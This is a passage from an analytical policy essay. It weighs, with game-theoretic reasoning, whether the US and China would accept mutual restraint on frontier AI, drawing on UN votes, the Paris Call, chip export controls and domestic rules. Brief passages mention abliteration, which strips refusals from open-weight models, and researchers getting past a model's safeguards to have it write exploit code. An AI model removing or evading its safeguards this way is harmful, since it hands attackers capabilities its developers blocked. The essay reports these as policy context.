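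Trust can grow only so much this way. A government that wanted to win might report the accidents that its rival was sure to notice and hide the revealing ones. By Kydd's reasoning, the steps may also carry too little risk to show much about a government's intentions.

The Cold War provides some support for starting with small agreements. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might be mistaken for an attack, which is close to what the AI channel is meant to do, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on missiles. The small agreements may not have caused the larger ones. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since the 1950s, and the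 missile crisis probably helped to produce both 1963 agreements. Better communication also did not end the arms race, as the Soviet Union expanded its arsenal from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

Critics worry that small agreements take the place of limits on what AI can do. By the time Xi reached Washington in September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest and American executives had called for a slowdown. The summit let both leaders show frightened voters, companies and foreign governments that they were doing something. If that relieves the pressure on them, a dialogue that cannot impose limits could make limits less likely. An incident channel might even encourage a government to take greater risks if it expected a quick phone call to contain the damage.

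This argument holds only if the two governments would otherwise have considered something stronger, and there is little sign of that. Neither had offered the other a pause on frontier AI before the summit, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments' belief in AI's value for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." The small agreements probably displaced very little. They could do more harm later, if an accident made leaders willing to consider real limits and the existing dialogue gave them an excuse to settle for less.

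Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make the existing agreements more useful without limiting frontier AI by defining what counts as an incident, naming the people who would answer an alert, and having Beijing state in its own words which military decisions a human must make. A government that wanted to win alone could also take these steps. But if the two leaders cannot settle even these details, a verifiable pause on frontier AI is a long way off, whether or not they prefer it to winning alone.

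## Votes at the United Nations and signatures at AI summits

Deals between Washington and Beijing are rare, and no two use the same wording. Multilateral texts are more common. Many governments take a position on the same words at the same time, and the United Nations considers some texts every year with few changes. We can therefore compare the United States and China with countries that have no hope of winning an AI race, and compare each government's position with the one it took a year or two earlier. But the texts are not legally binding, and none limits how capable an AI model may become.

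### What signing can reveal

Suppose that both countries are racing, and that signing a non-binding text has a small chance, k, of leading to real restraint by both. Signing also brings the government b, which is the goodwill it earns abroad minus any criticism at home. Signing is then worth

b + k(R − P).

A resolution or declaration either leads to restraint on both sides (R) or leaves both racing (P), so the payoff from winning alone (T) does not normally enter the choice to sign. A signature is therefore evidence about whether a government prefers R to P, but hardly any evidence about whether it prefers R to T. A government that hopes to sign, watch its rival hold back and then cheat has an extra reason to sign, which makes signatures less trustworthy.

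When k is small, a signature is weak evidence even about whether a government prefers R to P. In the earlier deadlock table, an open race is worth 3 and a truce 2. If k is 1 percent, signing lowers such a government's expected payoff by 0.01, so a little goodwill is enough to make it sign. A refusal is about as ambiguous. Suppose that signing would bring a president criticism at home worth 0.05 and no benefit abroad. A government with the stag-hunt payoffs, which values a truce at 4 and an open race at 2, expects to gain only 0.02 from the text, so it refuses, as the deadlock government would.

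| Text | Main request | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, late 2023 | Attention to the weapons' dangers | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI for sustainable development, March 2024 | Safe, human-centered AI | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| UN resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | Discussion among governments | For in 2024, against in 2025 | Not among the opponents in 2025 |
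| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Testing, incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Not among the first signers | Not among the first signers |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shared evaluation methods and incident alerts | Took part but did not sign | Did not sign |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Binding rules | Opposed | Not named among the opponents |
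| Russia's UN draft on AI governance, November 2026 | A UN role in discussing civilian AI | Opposed | Unclear |

### Two calls to control frontier models

Governments with little chance of winning the AI race wrote the text that came closest to asking for restraint. On September 21, 2026, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, joined by the president of the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

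Such an institution might one day administer a pause, but the signers agreed only to explore the idea. When a model crossed a threshold, governments would still have to meet and decide whether anyone should stop.

Norway, whose prime minister's name comes first on the list, cannot expect to build superintelligence before the United States or China, so it gives up very little by asking the leading countries to accept oversight. Its signature is good evidence that it fears losing a race, but we can infer little from it about what Norway would do if it were ahead.

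The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) pointed out that the United States and China were missing. Britain, France and Russia were also missing from the first list, and none of them is close to winning the race, so a desire to win may not explain why the two countries able to do so stayed off it. The five missing countries are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, where each has a veto. They may have disliked the idea of a new institution that could summon governments over a security matter without giving them a veto. They may also have had separate reasons, or planned to sign later, since the list stayed open.

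Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The text includes no new institution, and the signers promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help." Britain and France, which had not joined the September list, signed this weaker version. That fits the idea that they had objected to the institution, though France could hardly have refused to sign a text it had drafted at a meeting it hosted.

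The signers of the Paris Call committed to common methods for evaluating frontier models, to publishing non-sensitive findings, and to giving early warning of serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, but did not say when they would do so. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak, and that the text has no shared limits on risk. A country could therefore keep all of these promises while still trying to build more advanced AI than its rivals.

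Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, according to Stanciuc, but neither the United States nor China signed. Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

Despite the refusals, Washington and Beijing were evidently willing to discuss incident reports, test methods and alerts, but only with each other. Three days after the September call asked for shared incident reports, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for sharing them. The day after Bessent did not sign the Paris Call, he said that talks with China would cover test methods and alerts.

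Other parts of the two calls, including independent evaluators with real access and thresholds that would trigger a meeting, have no counterpart in the bilateral talks, at least in public. These parts would make secret racing harder, so a government that wanted to win would have good reason to leave them out. This is the strongest argument for treating the missing signatures as evidence about restraint, but it is weakened by other content in the texts that either government might dislike.

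The signers of the Paris Call also promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards," overseen by national authorities, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to regulating AI. They recognized a need for laws to settle who is responsible when AI does large-scale damage, including damage abroad. Governments promised confidential channels through which employees could report dangers without fear of retaliation, a clause Beijing might object to regardless of its views on an AI race. The signers also warned about abliteration, a technique for editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. It works on models with public weights, including those of many Chinese companies, although in the same passage the signers asked governments to preserve the benefits of publishing weights.

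Published versions of the Paris Call differ in their wording on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the subjects on which results are urgent, as does the Dutch version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without that word. This may only be a late edit that Canada missed, but governments negotiating an arms treaty would not have let the discrepancy pass.

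### The same government on similar texts

Votes on military AI allow a better comparison, because the UN General Assembly has voted on similar resolutions several times.

The first resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, came to a vote in late 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, lists Belarus, India, Mali and Russia as opponents. China and 10 other countries abstained. The group also says that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye had been investing heavily in autonomous weapons for air, land and sea. The United States was on neither list.

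Versions of this resolution have passed easily ever since. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, the 2024 text received 161 votes in favor, 3 against and 13 abstentions. The 2025 text passed by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It called on negotiators in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations." Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favor of the latest version.

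Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In a later article, Human Rights Watch (2024) blames the lack of results on this rule and on a few military powers that exploited it, naming India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

That article appeared in December 2024, while Biden was still president. His administration had supported the 2023 resolution in New York, which was not binding and which no single country could have blocked. If Human Rights Watch is right, the same administration helped to hold up talks in Geneva that might have produced a rule. In that case, anyone judging by the New York votes alone would have overestimated American interest in limiting autonomous weapons.

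A separate set of resolutions deals with military AI. The United States voted for one in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution, but China did not. The resolution authorized a three-day meeting in 2026 for governments to exchange views and called for UN officials to summarize them, but it did not require any military to give up weapons.

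The American delegation objected that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance of military AI. If the delegation meant what it said, it thought k was large enough to matter and preferred the present competition in military AI to a global regime (P > R). But a global regime is only one way to restrain military AI. The same administration later reported its Shenzhen understanding with China on military AI, so it may have objected to involving the other 190 or so governments rather than to restraint itself.

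The obvious explanation for the reversal is that Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. American military interests in AI can't have changed much in a year, and the text had barely changed. This is an unusually clear case of the "type shift" problem that Patell and Guest describe.

After the vote, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that the UN was starting another effort on the subject.

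That September, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, whose country had led the Geneva negotiations, said that 128 countries had agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters then wanted to move quickly to binding rules, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the November agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as a third opponent. The outcome can be described as progress toward rules by 2028, but Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the effort as stalled.

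These talks ended in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. While Bessent was telling CNBC that AI should not act alone in major military actions, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if the Shenzhen understanding covers only the decision to start an operation, the narrowest of Bessent's three descriptions of it. American resistance in Geneva makes that interpretation more likely.

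Opposition to a binding rule is better evidence than a vote on a meeting, because a binding rule could restrict the Pentagon. It suggests that, for autonomous weapons, the United States prefers an open race to the treaty its negotiators expected to get (P > R). The United States might still accept a different treaty. Even a government with the stag-hunt ranking might refuse a treaty on these weapons, because whether a drone picks its own targets depends on its software, which an army could change soon after an inspector left. Russia's siding with the United States doesn't settle the matter either, since Russia opposed even the first resolution and could have had its own reasons.

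### Who wrote the text

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, led by the United States. It concerned safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and called for putting people first in designing and using AI systems. China News Service reported that it passed by consensus, without a vote, so China and the United States could both accept it.

In late November 2026, the Assembly's economic committee took up another text on AI and development, which Russia had drafted. This time the committee split 79 to 57 in favor, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirmed that the UN should bring countries together to discuss civilian AI. It also addressed support for two UN bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

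The Americans complained that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. The European Union, for which Ireland spoke, objected that Russia's text strayed from something governments had already promised, and that it tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun. Britain said the vote itself proved the lack of consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia denied that the draft duplicated anything. None of the objections EconoTimes reports was about the danger of AI or slowing it down.

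Norway voted against this Russian draft two months after its prime minister had put his name at the top of a call for a new international institution to oversee frontier AI. Canada, Australia and Ireland had also signed the call, and they opposed the draft too. These four countries plainly did not object to international oversight itself, so the United States' opposition to the draft is weak evidence about its views on restraint.

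The identity of the drafter probably mattered more. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), whose source was Russia's deputy UN representative, described the result as a win over Western opposition. Russia's position also depended on the subject. In 2025 it voted against UN discussion of military AI. A year later it wanted more UN discussion of AI, but its own draft left out military uses. This suggests that Russia was not simply for or against UN authority.

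The reasons of supporters and abstainers had just as little to do with the risks of AI. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a say in the rules. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates that the two UN bodies already had. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue. EconoTimes does not report how China voted. Judging by the other countries' reasons, its vote would be better evidence of its relations with Russia and the developing world than of its view of an AI race.

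### An administration that votes no

American opposition to UN texts on AI is much less striking when compared with American votes on other subjects. In the same committee, the United States voted against a text on trade and development that 134 countries supported. It was also one of three countries to oppose a text on sand and dust storms, because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. In another session that week, the United States opposed several more texts, from a group that included ones on entrepreneurship, investment and tax cooperation, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports.

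The United States has voted the same way on weapons unrelated to AI. In October 2026, the disarmament committee approved a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1, with only the United States opposed. According to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report, the resolution had passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. A United Nations record shows that in 2025 only Israel, Ukraine and the United States opposed a text on transparency and confidence-building in outer space. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that tracks these votes, notes that the United States also asked for a vote on a resolution against an arms race in space, which 177 countries then supported.

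A change of administration does not fully explain the small-arms vote, because Trump was already president when the 2025 version passed without American objection. His administration's attitude hardened over the following year, so American votes can change within a single administration.

A general dislike of UN authority therefore explains the American votes on AI at least as well as a wish to win the AI race. It also fits Michael Kratsios's complaint that the dialogue with China must not drift toward "global governance", which closely matches the reason the American delegation gave for its vote in 2025. The outer-space votes are a partial exception, because an administration that rejects both confidence-building in space and talks on military AI might dislike restraint in any field where it expects to lead. But such a dislike would not account for the votes on dust storms or small arms.

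### China's easier position

China has avoided most of this awkwardness. It did not oppose the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons or the 2025 one on military AI, and its spokespeople regularly recommend the UN as the main channel for governing AI. China gives up little by supporting UN texts, which do not limit its companies. The texts also please the developing countries it wants to lead and make the United States look isolated.

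China builds autonomous weapons, so it had something to lose from limits on them when it abstained in 2023. Like the narrow definition it favored in 2018, the abstention suggests that China supports restraint in general but becomes less vocal when a text could affect its own armed forces, much as the Biden administration did in Geneva.

China's absence from the September call is harder to explain than the American one. China wants the UN to take charge of AI, so it might have welcomed a request that UN members explore a new institution. Beijing may have seen the call as a rival effort, since most of the signers were European and China has proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organization. Or it may have disliked the demand that independent evaluators get real access to companies' models. The second reason would be more relevant to whether Beijing wants restraint.

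The United States and China are not clearly divided over the scientific panel and the global dialogue. China says it supports exchanges on AI safety at the UN. The United States opposed the Russian draft that dealt with both bodies, but the reason it gave concerned favored technologies, not the bodies. Neither body would stop either country from building anything, because the panel would report on AI and the dialogue would discuss it.

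### How far a signature moves the estimate

A signature is weaker evidence that a government has the stag-hunt ranking if that government readily signs things. Suppose, with invented figures, that among governments that usually support UN texts, 95 percent of those with the stag-hunt ranking would sign a harmless text on AI, as would 90 percent of the others. Among governments that usually oppose UN texts, the figures are 10 percent and 5 percent, so those with the ranking are twice as likely to sign as those without it.

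| Government's habit | What it does | Stag-hunt governments that would do it | Other governments that would do it | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually supports UN texts | Signs | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Usually supports UN texts | Refuses | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Usually opposes UN texts | Signs | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| Usually opposes UN texts | Refuses | 90% | 95% | 29% |

On these figures, China's support for UN texts on AI and the Trump administration's opposition to them each move the estimate by about one point. A surprising act, such as the Trump administration signing the Paris Call, would move it more than another Chinese endorsement of the UN's role. China's absence from the September call should count for more than the American absence, but the estimate should not fall as far as 18 percent, because China's habit of support may not extend to texts by European governments.

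Even the 46 percent is high, because it assumes that stag-hunt governments are twice as likely as others to sign against their habit. T does not appear in the formula for the value of signing, so the formula gives little reason to expect that difference. A president might equally sign to please an ally or calm the stock market.

An agreement that required verification could be better evidence of what the two governments prefer. At a Security Council meeting on September 23, 2026, Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also proposed systems of evaluation and verification that would let states assess each other's frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both governments could sign the ban and keep racing, as they could after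 the nuclear pledge. Verification would require a government trying to win to give up its secrecy. If the leading government let foreign evaluators into its best laboratories, that would change the estimate about as much as the inspected halt in the earlier example, and much more than a signed promise to admit them someday.

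## Chips, spending and domestic rules

Export controls cost American companies sales and strain relations with Beijing, so they should be better evidence of Washington's preferences than a speech or a UN vote. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American law also covers many products that foreign firms make with American technology, so Washington can block a sale between two companies outside the United States.

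The controls amount to an attempt to make China hold back while American companies race. If they worked perfectly, the United States would have its unilateral lead (T) without needing China's consent. But wanting the controls does not show that a government ranks T above mutual restraint (R). A government that preferred mutual restraint but doubted China's word would want them too, because slowing China would make it less dangerous for the United States to slow down. That government would lift the controls in exchange for limits on Chinese AI, which one that preferred a unilateral lead should be less willing to do.

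### From buying chips to renting them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the chip export controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Days before Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended licensing and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

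Under these rules, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes one supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, which serves Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

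The bureau tried to close the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies significant computing power. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a foreign designer is not a restricted AI chip.

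Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model. The threshold applies across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing chips among them.

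The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online. Washington will therefore let Chinese companies rent American chips for these systems, but wants to stop them from training advanced models. Among its reasons for the restriction, the bureau lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These all concern what China might do with advanced AI, so they bear on S. The bureau can still license remote access case by case, so Washington could offer licenses in exchange for Chinese restraint, but the bureau doesn't mention such an exchange in its summary of the rule.

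American officials disagreed about how much friction with China to accept over the controls. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News. Commerce's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Some officials may have been ready to risk part of the American lead to protect a truce with China that covered trade rather than AI, but they lost the argument.

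### Why sell chips to a rival?

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips, which companies use to train and run advanced models. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A government that wanted the largest possible lead over its rival would not allow these sales.

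The conditions kept most of the American lead. For any one chip model, including the H200, exporters could ship China at most half as many as they shipped to customers in the United States. They had to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The bureau defended the change by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority." It kept the existing bans on military uses, but none of its new conditions limited how capable a Chinese company's civilian models could become.

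Money is one explanation for the sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for them for months, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ended October 25. If the tariff applied to the full price, it would have raised about $600 million.

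The sales were also useful in bargaining. Trump announced them after a summit with Xi, and Washington can later withhold licenses. Some officials also saw the sales as a way to keep China dependent. In July 2025, when the administration allowed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, Lutnick argued that China's developers should come to rely on American technology, which would make selling older chips a slower way of trying to win.

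None of these explanations involves a preference for mutual restraint. Selling chips to China helps it compete, which brings the two countries closer to an open race. The sales are good evidence that the Trump administration will not sacrifice every other goal for a larger lead. They also suggest that it is not very afraid of losing control of AI, since officials who expected to lose control would be unlikely to sell a rival the means to build more powerful models. This fits Trump's remark that the warnings were a hoax.

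Beijing was more reluctant than Washington to allow H200 sales. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments were still "trivial," although Washington had approved about 10 Chinese buyers (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The chips then began to arrive under Chinese import licenses. Each buyer's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

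Refusing the chips slowed Chinese companies, which needed more computing power. The stock in Hong Kong alone was almost 800 times the threshold in the November rule. If Beijing had expected the first superintelligence to arrive within a year or two and settle the balance of power, it would probably have let its companies take every chip they could get. It seems instead to expect a longer contest in which dependence on American suppliers is the greater danger. The refusal supports the view that Beijing is not rushing toward superintelligence, but it isn't evidence of restraint, because Beijing accepted slower progress so that it would be harder to stop later.

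### Paying for chips

Both governments have spent similarly large amounts on their own chip industries. Congress provided about $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, mostly as grants for factories in the United States. Companies that took the grants had to promise not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for 10 years. China set up its third national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, then about $47 billion. Its first two funds, from 2014 and 2019, together had about 340 billion yuan.

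The totals are only roughly comparable. China's funds buy shares in companies as investments, while American grants are gifts. Chinese provinces and cities add their own money. Both programs support chips for cars and phones as well as for AI.

Public spending on AI itself is harder to compare. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget, which covers one department for one year. In January 2025 China created a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, to spend over many years on companies across the industry. These figures do not show that China's government is trying harder, especially since American companies pay for most US frontier AI themselves.

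A government with almost any of the rankings would want to subsidize chips. One that wants to win needs them, and so does one that wants a truce but fears that its rival will cut it off. The spending matters more for which deals are possible, because it weakens the threat of throttling in Salib's plan. In the earlier deadlock example, throttling lowered China's payoff by 2.5 whenever it raced, which made a truce its best outcome. If Chinese chips halved that loss, winning alone would be worth 2.75 to China, a truce 2 and an open race 1.75, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If they reduced the loss to 0.5, China would be back in deadlock.

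Observers disagree about how soon this could happen. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind," according to AsiaOne, though he has a reason to present the controls as a success. James thinks the H200 came too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the home market. Both could be right, since a chip can sell well behind import barriers and still be a poor choice for training a frontier model. If the American advantage in chips is shrinking, Washington has more to gain by trading it for limits on Chinese AI now than by waiting. Washington has not publicly offered such a trade, which is mild evidence that it values its lead more than those limits.

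### American rules at home

In an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, Trump asked AI companies to let the government review frontier models before release. He opened the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by attributing American leadership in part to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." The National Security Agency runs the classified tests that the order calls for, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order explicitly does not authorize the government to require licenses for developing or distributing models.

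The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, while the final order asks companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the draft that the White House postponed in late May as nearly identical to the signed order, so the mandatory version may have been an older draft. Either way, the review concerns release, so a company can finish training a model, use it internally and start building the next one while the government runs its tests.

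On June 12, ten days after the order, the government went much further and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and had given a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had then found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

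On paper, this was a limit on foreign access, like the chip controls. But senior officials had spent the previous day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to the Politico report *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). That suggests they wanted it offline for everyone and used export controls as the quickest legal tool available. If so, the American government briefly took one of its country's best models away from Americans too, while the United States was ahead. Of the American measures of 2026, this came closest to the leading country holding back.

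The order fell well short of mutual restraint. It did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and no Chinese company had to do anything in return. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI." Suppose 50 percent of governments that prefer mutual restraint would have ordered such a withdrawal, and 40 percent of others (these figures are also invented). The withdrawal would then raise the estimated chance that Washington prefers restraint from 30 percent to about 35 percent.

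The withdrawal may also have done little to keep the capability from foreign users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. If Chinese models have the same dangerous capability, withdrawing American models will not remove the danger. A government might therefore want a joint limit on models that help hackers out of self-interest, even if it still wanted to win at everything else.

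The episode also made it harder to believe that the reviews are voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner calls the system that grew out of the June order "de facto" licensing. A company that declines a review now knows what the government can do to it three days after a release. The White House accord of September 2026, another set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, may work the same way. These commitments can make companies more careful, but they provide little evidence about whether the government would give up a lead, since it can relax its demands whenever it thinks China is catching up.

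### Why safety at home can make winning more attractive

Domestic safety rules can give a government a reason to race, though people sometimes take them as a sign that it is moving toward mutual restraint. In the earlier calculation for loss of control, if good safety rules at home cut the chance of losing control from 12 percent to 5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The government still takes the danger seriously, but because it has reduced that danger, it now has a reason to race even if the other side holds back.

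Safety rules can still be worthwhile, since they also reduce the harm from a race that is going to happen anyway. But a government that is concerned about risk may not be willing to stop. Its concern favors a joint halt only if it thinks its own precautions will not be enough.

### Chinese rules at home

China has regulated AI companies more tightly than the United States has. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim rules from several agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

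A technical standard from February 2024 sets the criteria for the assessments. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values," such as calls to overthrow the political system. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine, but none of the 31 involves an AI system escaping control.

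These rules limit the use of AI. The 2023 rules do not apply to companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a superintelligence under them without registering anything. Beijing would want such rules in any of the four games, whether or not it preferred mutual restraint, because it does not want chatbots to criticize the Communist Party.

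Even so, registration shows that Beijing will let its companies lose some time and money to keep control of what those companies release. This gives some support to Amodei's idea that the Party might limit its own AI out of fear for its hold on power. If leaders saw highly capable AI as a threat to the Party, they could use the existing regulator to keep it off the market, but they would need a different rule to stop a laboratory from training it.

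The AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wider set of dangers. According to Xinhua, Guo Jiakun said that version 3.0, released on September 14, 2026, updated the classification of AI risks and recommended technical and administrative measures against them. He linked China's approach with preventing misuse and keeping AI controllable. But recommendations are weaker than rules, and a company could follow advice on testing and monitoring while building ever more capable models. Because specialists had to write and revise the framework, it is better evidence than a speech would be that Chinese officials are working on the problem. It adds very little on whether China would stop if the United States did.

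| Measure | Limits how capable models can become? | Limits use at home? | Limits foreign access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Only for Chinese companies | No | Yes |
| US order on pre-release access, June 2026 | No | Delays release, if companies agree | Not its main purpose |
| US withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No | Yes, in practice, for less than three weeks | Yes |
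| White House accord, September 2026 | No binding limit | No binding limit | Not its main purpose |
| Chinese registration, since 2023 | No | Yes, for public services | No |
| Chinese safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | No, it makes recommendations | No, it makes recommendations | No |

The only capability limit in the table is one that the United States has imposed on its rival.

### Who may inspect whom

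The strongest evidence that either government prefers mutual restraint would be money spent on letting the other check on it. Washington is developing several kinds of inspection, but each either monitors others or serves only the United States. Under the January rule, an independent American laboratory must test samples of the H200s bound for China to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter claims. Exporters must list remote users in China and other restricted countries, and since November data centers abroad have had to identify the Chinese companies they serve. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they do not reach unauthorized places, according to ABC News.

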